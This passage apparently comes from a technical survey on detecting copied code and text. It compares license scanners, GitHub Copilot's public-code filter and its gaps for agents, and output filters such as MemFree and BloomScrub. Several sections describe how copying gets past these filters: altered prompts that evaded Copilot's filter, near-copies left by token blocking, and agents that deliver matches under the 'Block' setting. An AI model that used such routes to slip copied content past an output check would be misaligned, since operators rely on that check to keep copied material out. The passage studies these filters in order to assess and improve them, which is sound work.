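Jiang, Yuan and colleagues tested the step in which CENTRIS works out which library borrowed code from which, in *Third-Party Library Dependency for Large-Scale SCA in the C/C++ Ecosystem* (2023). They compiled 2,150 real cases of reuse among 1,035 libraries by examining directories, headers, licenses and README files. CENTRIS found 49% of these cases, and 36% of the cases it reported were correct.

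Wrong dates caused most of the false reports. The compression library zlib dates from 1995, but its developers later moved it to the version-control system Git and lost the earlier history, so its functions seem to date from September 2011. Copies of the same functions in rsync, a file-copying program, carry dates from 1998. Anyone comparing only the dates would conclude that zlib copied from rsync. Jiang and colleagues traced 1,336 of the 1,914 false reports and 215 of the 1,087 misses to date errors like this.

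The 10% threshold caused more misses. Lowering it to 1% raised recall from 49% to 69%, but precision fell to 18%. No single threshold suits every case, because programmers copy very different amounts of the same library. Other projects contained anywhere from 0.27% to 51% of zlib's functions.

Some edits also made the comparison of individual functions fail. SQLite, a database library, comes in a version that a script merges into a single file, adding a keyword to its functions. Jiang and colleagues measured a hash distance of 50 between the original and merged versions of one function. This is well above the limit of 30, so CENTRIS would treat them as different functions.

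*OSSFP* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested CENTRIS on a task closer to everyday scanning. The researchers looked for projects that keep third-party code in folders with names such as `third_party`, and identified the libraries inside. On 657 of these cases, CENTRIS had 57% recall and 64% precision. Wu and colleagues had an interest in the result because they had developed a competing tool, but their examples show the problem clearly. The Chromium browser contains three of the roughly 250 functions in the Stringencoders library. CENTRIS doesn't report the copying because about 1% of the library is below its threshold. *JC-Finder* (2025) describes the same problem in Java, where copying often falls below the threshold.

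| Test of CENTRIS | Cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and colleagues | 14,997 reported components | 91% | 94%, counting only copies lost to the threshold |
| Wu and colleagues | 657 libraries in labelled folders | 64% | 57% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2,150 cases of reuse between libraries | 36% | 49% |

OSSFP, the competing tool, reports a library if even one of its distinctive functions matches. It identifies these by discarding functions that came from elsewhere, do almost nothing or appear in many projects. With an index covering the same projects as CENTRIS's, OSSFP reached a recall of 92% and a precision of 68%.

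OSSFP achieved this even though its hashes match a changed function only if the changes are to spacing or comments. Nearly every copied library in the test still contained at least one distinctive function that nobody had edited, so OSSFP could identify the library without recognising the edited functions.

A tool that hashes whole files has fewer unedited pieces to match. Wu and colleagues also tested one such tool, the command-line scanner from the security company Snyk, and its recall was 29% on 896 cases. Snyk doesn't publish its index, so we can't tell how many misses were due to edited files and how many to sources missing from the index. Woo and colleagues isolated the effect of matching whole files by recounting their own results. Only 60% of the components that CENTRIS had found would have passed the 10% threshold if it had counted unchanged files instead of functions.

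Compiled programs are even harder to scan, because compilation removes most of the features of the source code. BDBA, a commercial scanner, found 59% of the components in Jiang and colleagues' set of 128 compiled files. In *Understanding the Limitations of C/C++ Binary Third-Party Library Detection Tool*, Liu (2026) reports a similar average recall for existing tools, below 60%, and a precision of about 75%.

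### Misses caused by the index

A scanner can also miss an unchanged copy because its index doesn't contain the source. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA*, measured this by running the same matching algorithm, their reconstruction of OSSFP, with two indexes. The first covered 12,859 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and the second covered 193,026, including many obscure ones.

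On 3,386 known uses of libraries, recall rose from 73.6% to 96.3% with the larger index. Misses fell from 894 to 127, so the smaller index accounted for about six in seven of the original misses. Of those original misses, 95% involved projects that fewer than 100 people had starred as favourites, so programmers evidently copy from many projects with few stars.

Precision stayed at about 83% with the larger index, but a new kind of error appeared. Popular libraries have many modified versions, and a scanner can easily name the wrong one. Such versions of zlib, the data-format library cJSON and other libraries caused 102 of the 649 false reports.

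Zhu and colleagues took their known cases from labelled folders, as Wu and colleagues had. As a result, neither recall figure applies to code that a programmer pasted into an ordinary file without recording its source, which is the kind of copying a scanner most needs to find.

### What V1SCAN and TIVER added

Two tools developed after CENTRIS, also at Korea University, examine how a copy differs from its source. This matters for security because even a small copy can carry a flaw into a new project. For example, the game engine Godot contained a single file from the JPEG-compressor library, and a malicious image could trigger a known flaw in that file.

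In *V1SCAN*, Woo, Choi and colleagues (2023) looked for known flaws in ReactOS, a free operating system compatible with Windows. They used CENTRIS to identify the components and their versions, then looked up each version in a database of flaws. This gave 5 correct results and 47 false ones, mostly because CENTRIS had identified the wrong versions. Even with the right version, a lookup can report a flaw that isn't there, because developers often leave out the flawed code or repair it without updating the rest of the library.

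They also tried VUDDY, a tool that compares functions directly and ignores changes to the names of parameters, local variables and called functions. Together, the methods found 27 flaws, of which VUDDY found 13. In six cases, the function in ReactOS had less than 60% line similarity to the published flawed version. Ignoring names was not enough to recognise functions that had changed this much.

V1SCAN found 26 of the 27 flaws, with one false report. It sorts the functions of each component into unchanged, changed and unused, which removes many false reports. It also searches for the specific lines that cause a flaw, so edits elsewhere in a function matter less. Across ten programs, its recall was 91%, measured against the flaws that V1SCAN and two competing tools had found. The method relies on published security patches to identify in advance which lines matter, and a filter looking for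 copied code has no such guide.

In *TIVER*, Choi and Woo (2025) found that 67% of the copied components in 2,025 C and C++ projects mixed code from several versions of the original. ReactOS, for example, contained 68 files from six versions of the library Libxml2. CENTRIS assigns one version to a whole component and identified this one as 2.10.0, which has two known flaws. But the ReactOS developers had already replaced the affected files with files from a later version.

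TIVER instead assigns a version to each function, separates repeated copies of the same library, and removes stray matches with common code. Choi and Woo found that this removal step had precision and recall between 86% and 87%. TIVER makes CENTRIS's reports more accurate, but it doesn't recover components that CENTRIS missed, because it starts from the CENTRIS list.

A scanner that identifies the wrong version of a project could also report the wrong license terms if the project has changed its license, as chardet did.

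### Tracing renamed fragments

Gurioli and colleagues tested a task closer to checking a model's output. They cut fragments of 7 to 480 tokens from known pieces of code and measured how well three methods traced each fragment to its source: winnowing, OLMoTrace's search for exact runs, and their own hybrid of embedding search and winnowing. The largest test searched 100,000 indexed snippets.

To imitate a model that adapts code to its user's project, the researchers renamed some of the words in the fragments. Each word that had more than three characters and appeared more than twice had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random eight-character string of letters and digits. The same string replaced the word everywhere it appeared.

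They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank. A search scores 1 if the true source comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and 0 if it doesn't appear. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over all searches:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_Q) / Q

Here *Q* is the number of searches and each *r* is the rank of the true source. If four searches rank the source first, second, fourth and not at all, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4, or about 44%. The score depends on how high the method ranks each source, so a score of 84% doesn't mean that the method missed 16% of the sources.

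| Fragment length | Average lines of code | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 2.2 | 31.4% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 53.4% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 240 tokens | 19.4 | 59.1% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 67.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

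None of the methods reliably ranked the source first with one or two lines of code, but winnowing and the hybrid method usually did with about six.

The OLMoTrace column isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because Gurioli and colleagues put all of the OLMoTrace fragments through the renaming program, but only half of the fragments for winnowing and the hybrid method. This difference probably explains little of the 45-point gap at 60 tokens, since the hybrid method's average score fell by only 3.2 points when they raised the chance of replacing each word from 20% to 60%.

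The renaming was also mild. A fragment with three eligible words has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of passing through the program unchanged. Half of the fragments for winnowing and the hybrid method skipped the program, so about three quarters of those with three eligible words would remain exact copies. A model that renamed every variable would be a harder test, especially for a method that keeps names during normalization.

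The index also contained the source of every fragment in the test, so the scores include no misses from incomplete coverage. They don't measure how often a method would wrongly name a source for original code, either.

Gurioli and colleagues left out near-miss and same-function copies because such code might derive from one source or generalise from many, so there is no single correct answer to score against. BigCloneBench includes these classes, but its mislabelled pairs make recall figures for the least similar copies unreliable. Gurioli and colleagues also cite an experiment on prose, in which a detector's accuracy fell from 100% on verbatim plagiarism to 88% on paraphrase and 62% on borrowed ideas.

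### Searching the web for an origin

CodeGenLink uses a language model with web search to find related pages, and shows the user only those whose code exceeds a chosen level of similarity to the output. It doesn't need a prepared index, so it can work even when the code-generating model's training data is secret.

The tool's developers tested it on 201 programming tasks. The searches returned 541 links, of which human reviewers judged only 43, or 8%, highly relevant to the generated code. The comparison removed most of the rest. With a clone detector and a threshold of 50%, precision was 88% on one set of tasks and 90% on the other. Raising the threshold to 80% increased precision to 100% on both sets, but the tool then showed fewer links.

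The developers chose the first set of 101 tasks because earlier work had already found a relevant link for each, so ordinary requests may give worse results. The developers did not measure recall, because nobody knows the complete list of sources for generated code. When CodeGenLink shows no link, the code may be original, the search may have missed the page, or the source may never have been on the public web.

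### From whole projects to fragments

A high recall for whole projects doesn't imply a high recall for model outputs, because a scanner usually has many chances to recognise the same component in a project. Suppose each copied function has an independent 50% chance of changing too much to match. If a project contains ten functions from one library, the chance that a scanner recognises none of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a model outputs only one of those functions, the chance of missing it is one in two. OSSFP's recall of 92% depends on having many chances to recognise each component.

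CENTRIS's 10% threshold wouldn't work for fragments. Curl has more than 2,200 functions, so even an exact copy of one complete function would match less than 0.05% of the library. An output filter needs a measure based on the length of the output, such as containment.

Hashing whole functions also fails when a model reproduces only part of one. Only 9% of Gurioli and colleagues' 60-token fragments included the complete snippet they came from, so a hash of the complete snippet would miss the other 91%, even if the code were unchanged. Filters for code suggestions therefore need to match shorter units, such as the overlapping n-grams that winnowing uses.

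Scanners can also use evidence outside the code. Jiang and colleagues used folder names, header files and licenses to correct many of CENTRIS's errors about which library had borrowed from which. Their method raised precision from 36% to 88% and recall from 49% to 63%. A model's output usually lacks this evidence. If it matches a function that appears in zlib, rsync and dozens of other projects, the filter can use information about those projects, but nothing in the output shows which one the model learned from.

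This ambiguity matters little to a filter that blocks every match, since a match with any of the projects triggers it, but matters a great deal to a filter that names a source and its license. A filter that names sources has the same problem with nested copies as DéjàVu, and it needs reliable dates or other records to find the original.

The finding about index coverage applies to model outputs because a model can learn from obscure repositories as well as popular ones. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that an operator whose index covers only well-known projects may gain more from adding sources than from improving the comparison method.

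The scanner studies provide the least evidence on how heavily models change the code they copy. Developers who copied libraries in the CENTRIS study left most of the code unchanged, but a model can rename and restructure a function as it writes. Meeus and colleagues studied such restructuring, but they counted only functions whose text differed substantially from the original, so their results don't give a general miss rate. To estimate one, an operator would need a sample of real outputs with known sources, sorted by length and by how much the model had changed the source code.

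## What do the filters in AI coding assistants check, and what do they leave out?

GitHub (2021) compared a large sample of Copilot's suggestions with the code in the model's training data to find out how often the assistant recited existing code. The suggestions had been made to nearly 300 employees who used Copilot in their daily work while it was still in development. GitHub then proposed turning the software from this study into a feature that would warn users about copied code.

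### The 2021 recitation study

The sample contained 453,780 Python suggestions from 396 user weeks. A user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

A program first looked for runs of "words" that a suggestion shared with the training data. It ignored spaces and line breaks but counted every bracket and punctuation mark as a word, so an average line of code had about ten words. It kept a suggestion if the shared run had at least 60 words, or about six lines. Code the programmer had already typed counted towards the 60, because Copilot might have helped write that too.

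Only 473 suggestions, or 0.1%, had a run that long. The researchers sorted them by hand and removed near-repeats, which left 185. Of these, 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a common task. The other 41, which GitHub called recitations, overlapped more specifically with existing code. They occurred about once every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

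All 41 passages that Copilot recited occurred in at least ten files, and 35 occurred in more than 100. One was the GNU General Public License, which Copilot suggested as the start of an empty file. The license had appeared more than 700,000 times in training. Copilot recited code most often near the beginning of a file, where it had little of the programmer's code as context.

GitHub estimated that about 17% of the passages the program found would be recitations if repeats counted, so a filter that used only the automatic step would have flagged about five uninteresting passages for every recitation. The program kept only exact matches, so the study also can't show how often Copilot copied code and changed it. GitHub acknowledged that some copies had an obvious source but were hard for its tool to detect.

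### From blocking to code referencing

In June 2022, GitHub gave users the option to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. In GitHub's *Preview* of its plans for 2023, the company acknowledged that blocking didn't suit every situation. Its example was a line from programs that use React, a library for building web pages:

```javascript
const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))
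```

This line occurs in thousands of files, under many licenses, because it is the conventional way to start a React program. Blocking it would not help a programmer who doesn't recognise it and wants to find the React project, read its documentation or give credit. On its own, the line was also far too short for the 2022 filter to block, at only 62 characters without spaces.

GitHub responded with code referencing, which shows users the files that a suggestion matches and any licenses it can find for them. GitHub began a private beta in August 2023 and later made the feature generally available. Users can now block matches or allow them with references, unless their employer pays for Copilot, in which case the employer chooses.

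### One suggestion under each setting

Suppose a programmer opens an empty JavaScript file and types `function fizzBuzz()`. FizzBuzz is a beginners' exercise: print the numbers from 1 to 100, but print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. GitHub recommends it as a way to test code referencing, because Copilot usually suggests a common solution that matches public code. The completed function might look like this:

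```javascript
function fizzBuzz() {
  for (let i = 1; i <= 100; i++) {
    if (i % 3 === 0 && i % 5 === 0) {
      console.log('FizzBuzz');
    } else if (i % 3 === 0) {
      console.log('Fizz');
    } else if (i % 5 === 0) {
      console.log('Buzz');
    } else {
      console.log(i);
    }
  }
}
```

According to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, Copilot sends the model the code around the cursor and context such as snippets from other open files. The model returns a suggestion, and GitHub filters it for harmful content, insecure code and matches with public code. To find matches, GitHub removes all whitespace and compares suggestions of more than about 150 characters with its index of that code. This function has 185 characters without whitespace. The programmer typed 18 of them, so the suggestion has 167 and is long enough to be compared without them.

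Under the "Block" setting, GitHub hides matching suggestions from the programmer. It also hides near matches, but it doesn't define how near a match has to be. Ippolito and colleagues got copied code past the 2022 filter by changing their prompts.

Under the "Allow" setting, Copilot displays the suggestion as usual and adds a log entry if the programmer presses Tab to accept it. GitHub's sample entry, for FizzBuzz in a JetBrains code editor, records the time, the file and the position of the new code, followed by links to two matching files. One is labeled GPL-3.0, a license that requires derived works to keep the same terms, and the other is labeled NOASSERTION.

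NOASSERTION, which some of Copilot's logs show as "unknown", means that GitHub found no license for the matching code. A programmer generally needs permission to copy code that has no license, so the label does not mean that the code is free to use. Many people have written nearly the same solution to FizzBuzz, so a match with one project labeled GPL-3.0 is very weak evidence that the code came from there.

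These references are easy to overlook. Copilot logs a match only after the programmer accepts the code, and in Visual Studio Code they have to open the Output window and select the right log to see it. Copilot Chat makes matches more visible with a linked notice at the end of the response or below the code.

### Limits of the index and the check

The index covers all public repositories on GitHub.com but, according to GitHub, excludes private repositories and any code outside GitHub. The index may lack recent code because the company refreshes it only every few months. It may also lack code from repositories that their owners deleted before the last refresh, even though a model could have been trained on that code. Links can lead to files that someone has since moved or deleted.

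In the 2021 study, the index was the model's own training data. The current filter covers models from several companies, whose training data may include code that was never on GitHub. If a model reproduces a function from a project hosted elsewhere, the filter can find it only if a public GitHub repository also contains a copy.

One advantage of using a separate index is that the same filter works for any model. GitHub states that outputs from Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code pass through its check for public code, "when applied". It warns that Kimi may be less aligned than Copilot's other models and more likely to produce harmful content. That doesn't affect the check for copied code, which runs separately from the model.

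This holds only when GitHub handles the output. Users can connect Copilot to a model provider of their choice. In Copilot Chat, the responses still pass through GitHub's systems, but GitHub's *Application card* for Chat says only that they "may have content filtering". In Copilot CLI, the command-line version, the responses bypass GitHub, so its filter cannot check them.

Code referencing for inline suggestions also doesn't check code that the user has written or altered. If a programmer pastes in a function from another chatbot or rewrites part of a suggestion, Copilot won't look for that code's source. The finished file may therefore contain copied code even if the log is empty.

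### Agents can deliver matches despite the block setting

The largest gap is in agents, which write whole changes to a project instead of a few lines at a time. Copilot's cloud agent takes a written task, works on it in a temporary environment and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for people to review. GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (February 2026) that the agent's session logs would highlight matching code and link to the original. But the agent doesn't support blocking, so it can still put matching code in the pull request when a user or organisation has chosen "Block". GitHub only records the match in the log.

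GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes similar gaps in two other products. Copilot CLI can create and edit files on the user's computer, and Spark builds and deploys complete web applications from a description in ordinary language. Both may produce matching code under the "Block" setting. GitHub also provides no references to the source of matching code in Spark. Spark's users don't need to write any code themselves, so they may be less likely than programmers to recognise a copied passage.

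| Product | What happens to a match under "Block" | Where GitHub provides references to matches it doesn't block |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | GitHub hides it | In the editor's log, after the user accepts the code |
| Copilot Chat | GitHub blocks it | With the response |
| Cloud agent | The agent can deliver it | In the session log |
| Copilot CLI | The agent can deliver it | CLI is not on GitHub's list of products with references |
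| Spark | The agent can deliver it | Nowhere |

The third-party coding agents available within GitHub have the same protections and limitations as the cloud agent, so switching to one doesn't close the gap. The Copilot desktop app is built on Copilot CLI, so it probably has the same gap as the CLI.

GitHub's announcement didn't explain why the cloud agent can't block matches. One likely difficulty is that an agent's work is harder to interrupt. A programmer can keep typing when GitHub hides an inline suggestion, but removing a function from the middle of an agent's change might break the rest of the change. The agent would need to be told that its code had matched, then write and test a different version. It would also learn from this feedback what gets past the filter.

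A reviewer can still find the matches in the cloud agent's session log. The agent links to the log in every commit message, the note that accompanies each saved set of changes. This works as a safeguard only if the reviewer opens the log and looks for matches, as well as reading the code, before accepting the change.

GitHub advises the cloud agent's users to take the same precautions as with any code they didn't originate, including scanning it for intellectual property problems. An organisation that follows this advice again relies on license scanners, with the miss rates that Woo, Jiang, Wu and their colleagues measured. One advantage of scanning after the agent has finished is that the scanner can examine the complete change, including code that the agent assembled from several smaller outputs.

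### How often the filter finds a match

GitHub currently states that matches typically occur in less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions, so the actual rate could be much lower. In the 2021 study, each user received an average of 1,146 Python suggestions a week. At that pace, a match rate of 1% would mean about eleven matches a week, while the 0.1% GitHub measured at the time meant about one. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the study used a threshold of 60 words and the current filter looks for about 150 characters.

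The match rate also varies widely around that average. GitHub reported that matches almost never occurred when Copilot was working in an existing application with plenty of surrounding code, but were far more common in empty or nearly empty files. A programmer who starts many small projects could therefore see many more matches than one who maintains a large program.

It is hard to apply either figure to agents, because the percentages count short suggestions and an agent's change can contain many passages of that length. Suppose a change has 100 passages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a match. The chance of at least one match is

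1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. With a 1% chance for each passage, it rises to 63%. Real matches tend to come in bursts, so fewer changes would contain one than this calculation suggests. Agents may also have a different rate per passage. They often create new files, where Copilot's matches were most common, but they can read the rest of the project first, which gives them more context than an inline suggestion in an empty file.

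These rates count only the matches GitHub's software found. They leave out copies whose source is not in the index, as well as restructured copies like those Meeus and colleagues studied, so the amount of copying could be well above the match rate. GitHub also produced these figures itself and has a commercial interest in a low number. Outsiders can check part of the 2021 study because GitHub published the matching passages and links to examples of their sources, but it has given no comparable detail for the current figure.

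### Microsoft's version for other developers

GitHub worked with Microsoft, its parent company, to offer the same matching service to developers of other AI tools. Microsoft sells it through its Azure cloud platform as Protected Material Detection for Code. A developer sends a model's output to the service, which reports whether the output matches code from GitHub and, if so, returns links and any license it found. The developer then chooses whether their own software blocks the code, labels it or requests another version from the model.

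Microsoft illustrates the service with a short Python game in which the player moves a red rectangle. The sample response reports a match, with links to five repositories and the license label NOASSERTION. Several of the repositories have names that suggest tutorials or lessons. As with FizzBuzz, many people share the matched code. The word "protected" in the product's name is also misleading, since the service detects matches without determining whether copyright protects the code.

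The Azure service's index is much older than Copilot's. Microsoft warns that the service won't detect code added to GitHub after April 6, 2023, while GitHub refreshes Copilot's index every few months. A tool that uses Azure's check with a recent model could reproduce a library first published in 2024 word for word without triggering a match. With an index that stops in 2023, the service is likely to miss more matches each year.

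The check is also optional in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, although some customers may need it to qualify for Microsoft's copyright commitment.

Azure has a separate check for prose, with a different threshold for each kind of material. Microsoft allows up to 11 words of a song's lyrics and up to 200 characters of a news article. For recipes, it allows lists of ingredients and basic instructions but flags personal stories and creative descriptions of 40 characters or more. The index is narrow here too. Its "selected web content" category covers only the health website WebMD, so a model could copy a page from a competing health site without a match in that category.

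## What can an exact-match filter guarantee?

An exact-match filter can guarantee that no output shares a run of *n* or more consecutive characters or tokens with an indexed source, once the software has normalized both. The operator chooses *n*, the match threshold. If N(y) is the normalized output, the guarantee is:

no string of length n or more occurs both in N(y) and in N(c), for any source c in the index

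The filter only needs to look for runs of length *n*, because every longer run contains one. A Bloom filter can support this guarantee, since its only errors are false positives.

### The conditions

The index has to contain every source that the operator wants to catch, since the guarantee doesn't cover any others.

The system also has to check every output as a whole. Suppose a filter looks for runs of 50 characters, and a chat service checks each answer in separate pieces as the model writes it. If a copied run of 98 characters is split evenly across two pieces, each piece contains only 49 of them, so the filter misses the copy. To prevent this, neighbouring pieces must overlap by at least 49 characters, or n − 1 for a filter that looks for runs of n characters.

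Finally, the system has to refuse to answer when it can't remove a match. Otherwise it delivers the match, so the filter usually keeps matches out of the output but can't guarantee it.

The guarantee also depends on whether the filter compares characters or tokens. Most models can write the same word as several different sequences of tokens, so a filter that compares tokens can miss a passage that matches a source character for character.

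### Blocking one token at a time

Ippolito and colleagues built a filter called MemFree that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete an n-gram in the index, MemFree sets its probability to zero, and the model chooses from the remaining tokens. The check includes the end of the prompt, so it also catches a copied passage that begins in the prompt and continues in the model's output.

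Suppose the index contains the sentence "the ship left the harbour before the storm arrived", the model has memorized it, and the filter blocks runs of four words. The model has already written "the ship left":

| Word the model prefers | Four-word run it would complete | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the | the ship left the | Blocked; the model writes "our" |
| harbour | ship left our harbour | Allowed |
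| before | left our harbour before | Allowed |
| the | our harbour before the | Allowed |
| storm | harbour before the storm | Blocked; the model writes "gale" |
| arrived | before the gale arrived | Allowed |

The output "the ship left our harbour before the gale arrived" satisfies the guarantee, although seven of its nine words are the same as in the source. After each substitution, the next three words can match the source because every run that includes the substitute is new.

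MemFree almost never has to refuse, because it would run out of permitted tokens only if every token in the model's vocabulary completed an indexed n-gram. But it can't change the tokens before the blocked one, so it always leaves the first n − 1 tokens of a copied run in the output.

The guarantee does set a minimum on how much a copied passage must change. Cut a passage of *T* tokens into separate blocks of *n* tokens. Each complete block must contain at least one edit, or the filter would have found it. The number of edits is therefore at least

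⌊T/n⌋

that is, T/n rounded down. With n = 10, a 50-token passage needs at least five edits and can otherwise stay the same. With a threshold of 150 characters, a 1,500-character passage could pass with ten changed characters, less than 1% of the text.

### What MemFree left behind

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could index the actual training data. They stored only the 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in that data.

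They used 30,000 passages from the Pile, chosen to range from rare to heavily repeated. For each one, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and had it generate the next 50, always taking the most likely token that the filter allowed. The largest model reproduced the continuation exactly for more than 12,000 passages without the filter and for four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so their 10-grams weren't in the index.

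This is strong evidence that the filter stops exact copies of indexed text. The experiment can't show how often copying occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers took their prompts from the training data and deliberately included many repeated passages.

The filter reduced near-copies much less. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. The average score rose with model size without the filter, but stayed at about 0.6 for all sizes with it, which still indicates considerable overlap. Many of the outputs that scored above 0.9 were lists of numbers or other repetitive text, but the filter also let through prose with trivial changes, such as "Wildife" for "Wildlife" or "claims" for "claim".

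For 0.16% of the passages, the filtered output's BLEU score against the source was more than 0.1 higher than the unfiltered output's. A model can deviate from a memorized text without a filter, and blocking a token can return it to that text.

The researchers also measured near-copies with no filter in place. When they counted outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75 as well as exact copies, they found up to twice as much memorization. They chose 0.75 by reading examples, and they warn that the cutoff could miss some copies and include text that a human reader wouldn't consider copied.

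Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot in 2022 and found that both ordinary and altered prompts could get near-copies of code past the filter.

### Rewriting the whole answer

BloomScrub, the system that Zhang and colleagues developed, waits until the model has finished and then has a language model rewrite the answer:

1. The software uses a Bloom filter to find quotes from indexed sources in the answer.
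2. If every quote is shorter than the threshold, for example 50 characters, the system delivers the answer.
3. Otherwise, the rewriting model receives the answer and a list of the quotes, with an instruction to remove them.
4. The system checks the new version and repeats the process, up to a set number of rewrites.
5. If the last version it checked still contains a quote that is too long, the system can refuse to answer.

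Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 28,000 *New York Times* articles to make it likely to copy them. They gave it the first 200 tokens of each article and compared its output with the real continuation. They also asked it questions about facts in the articles and scored the answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. The BloomScrub results here are without refusal.

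| Defence | Longest run copied from the real continuation | Outputs quoting more than 50 characters from any article | Question-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 63.7% | 44.2% |
| MemFree | 73 | 33.4% | 45.0% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 10.9% | 47.8% |

BloomScrub removed more copying than MemFree and had almost no effect on the question-answering score. The pattern was similar on 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where the longest copied run fell from 314 characters to 50 with BloomScrub and to 164 with MemFree. The question-answering score stayed at 27.7% with BloomScrub and fell to 25.8% with MemFree.

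The question-answering score mostly measures whether the model can still state facts from the articles. When another language model graded the continuations themselves on a five-point scale, rewriting lowered the scores for relevance, faithfulness to the article and avoidance of invented facts by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the *Times* articles.

When Zhang and colleagues told the rewriting model which quotes to remove, 10.9% of outputs had more than 50 copied characters, compared with 16.8% when they asked for a rewrite without listing the quotes.

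MemFree's substitutions are usually local. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that MemFree only slightly increased the number of edits separating an output from its source, while BloomScrub increased it more. They suggest this is because BloomScrub's rewriting model can reorganise a whole passage.

### Why the certificate depends on refusal

BloomScrub's protection is "certified", as Zhang and colleagues describe it, only when the operator switches on refusal, which is optional. Suppose refusal is off and the system allows two rewrites. If it finds a long quote in the original answer and another in the first rewrite, it produces a second rewrite but doesn't check it, because it has reached its limit.

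If refusal is off, the system delivers the second rewrite unchecked. If refusal is on, it discards that rewrite, because the last version it checked contained a long quote. In that mode, every answer it delivers has passed a check, but it sometimes refuses when one more check would have shown that the second rewrite was clean.

Refusal reduced the share of outputs with more than 50 copied characters from 10.9% to zero on the *Times* articles and from 5.6% to zero on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Since the outputs were otherwise the same, the system must have refused at least that often on each set. The average relevance score on the *Times* articles fell from 2.9 to 2.6.

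Some of the quotes that cause refusals are harmless. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is a 62-character name, and an answer about the church can hardly avoid it. Of the long quotes left after rewriting, 27% in the *Times* set and 43% in the other contained a name of at least 30 characters. Without a defence, the figures were 12% and 10.5%. The rewriting model had removed many ordinary quotes but kept names it couldn't sensibly change. An operator could exempt such names, but the guarantee would then not cover them.

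### Removing a match doesn't change the origin

MemFree and BloomScrub reduce how closely an output resembles its source, but the content still comes from that source. If a model reproduces a news article and BloomScrub rewrites it, the result may still present the same facts in the same order because the rewriting model worked from the copied text. With MemFree, the model continues to follow the memorized passage between substitutions.

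Rewriting a matched passage can make its source harder to find. Before the rewrite, a search for a 300-character quote would probably lead to the original article. The same search on the new wording finds nothing, so a user who wanted to credit the reporter has lost the best clue. Later scans with other exact-match tools will also miss it. An operator can keep the evidence by looking up the matched text in a searchable index and recording its source before rewriting it.

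Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing quotations is "likely insufficient" to prevent infringement, and that guaranteed protection against non-literal copying remains an open problem. But they argue that quotations are still worth removing, because long word-for-word excerpts carry the greatest legal risk and one serious case could bring an expensive lawsuit. A filter that reliably prevents the most obvious copying is useful to an operator worried about that risk. But an overseer who wants to know whether an output derives from a particular source learns very little from a clean result after the output has been rewritten.

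### How often models produce near-copies

A model often has several slightly different versions of a memorized passage available, so blocking the exact wording can simply lead it to another version. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured this by adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies they could find:

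near-copy probability = sum of q(v | p) over every continuation v within ε edits of the source

As before, q(v | p) is the probability that the model writes *v* after the prompt *p*. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The paper sets ε to 5 for 50-token passages. There are far too many possible near-copies to check one by one, so the paper introduces a search that follows only the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step. The search can miss near-copies but never counts false ones, so its total is a lower bound.

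For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact 50-token continuation. One near-copy was slightly more likely, at 14.8%. Together, the exact copy and the near-copies had a probability of at least 71.6%. A test that counted only exact copies of all 50 tokens would catch at most one in five of these outputs.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. With OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable when near-copies counted. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* were extractable only as near-copies. For 80% of these, the model could not have produced the exact text, because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The problem grew with model size, as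 the smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 passages that were extractable only as near-copies.

These figures overstate what a well-designed filter would miss. Many of the differences were in the spacing around punctuation, and normalization would remove them. By the calculation above, a filter that blocks 10-token runs would also catch any copy of a 50-token passage with four or fewer edits. The results apply more directly to filters that block only long runs.

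### Limiting how far a model can follow its memory

Several recent methods change the model's probabilities and need no index of sources. They can reduce near-copying, but their guarantees are probabilistic and don't rule out copies.

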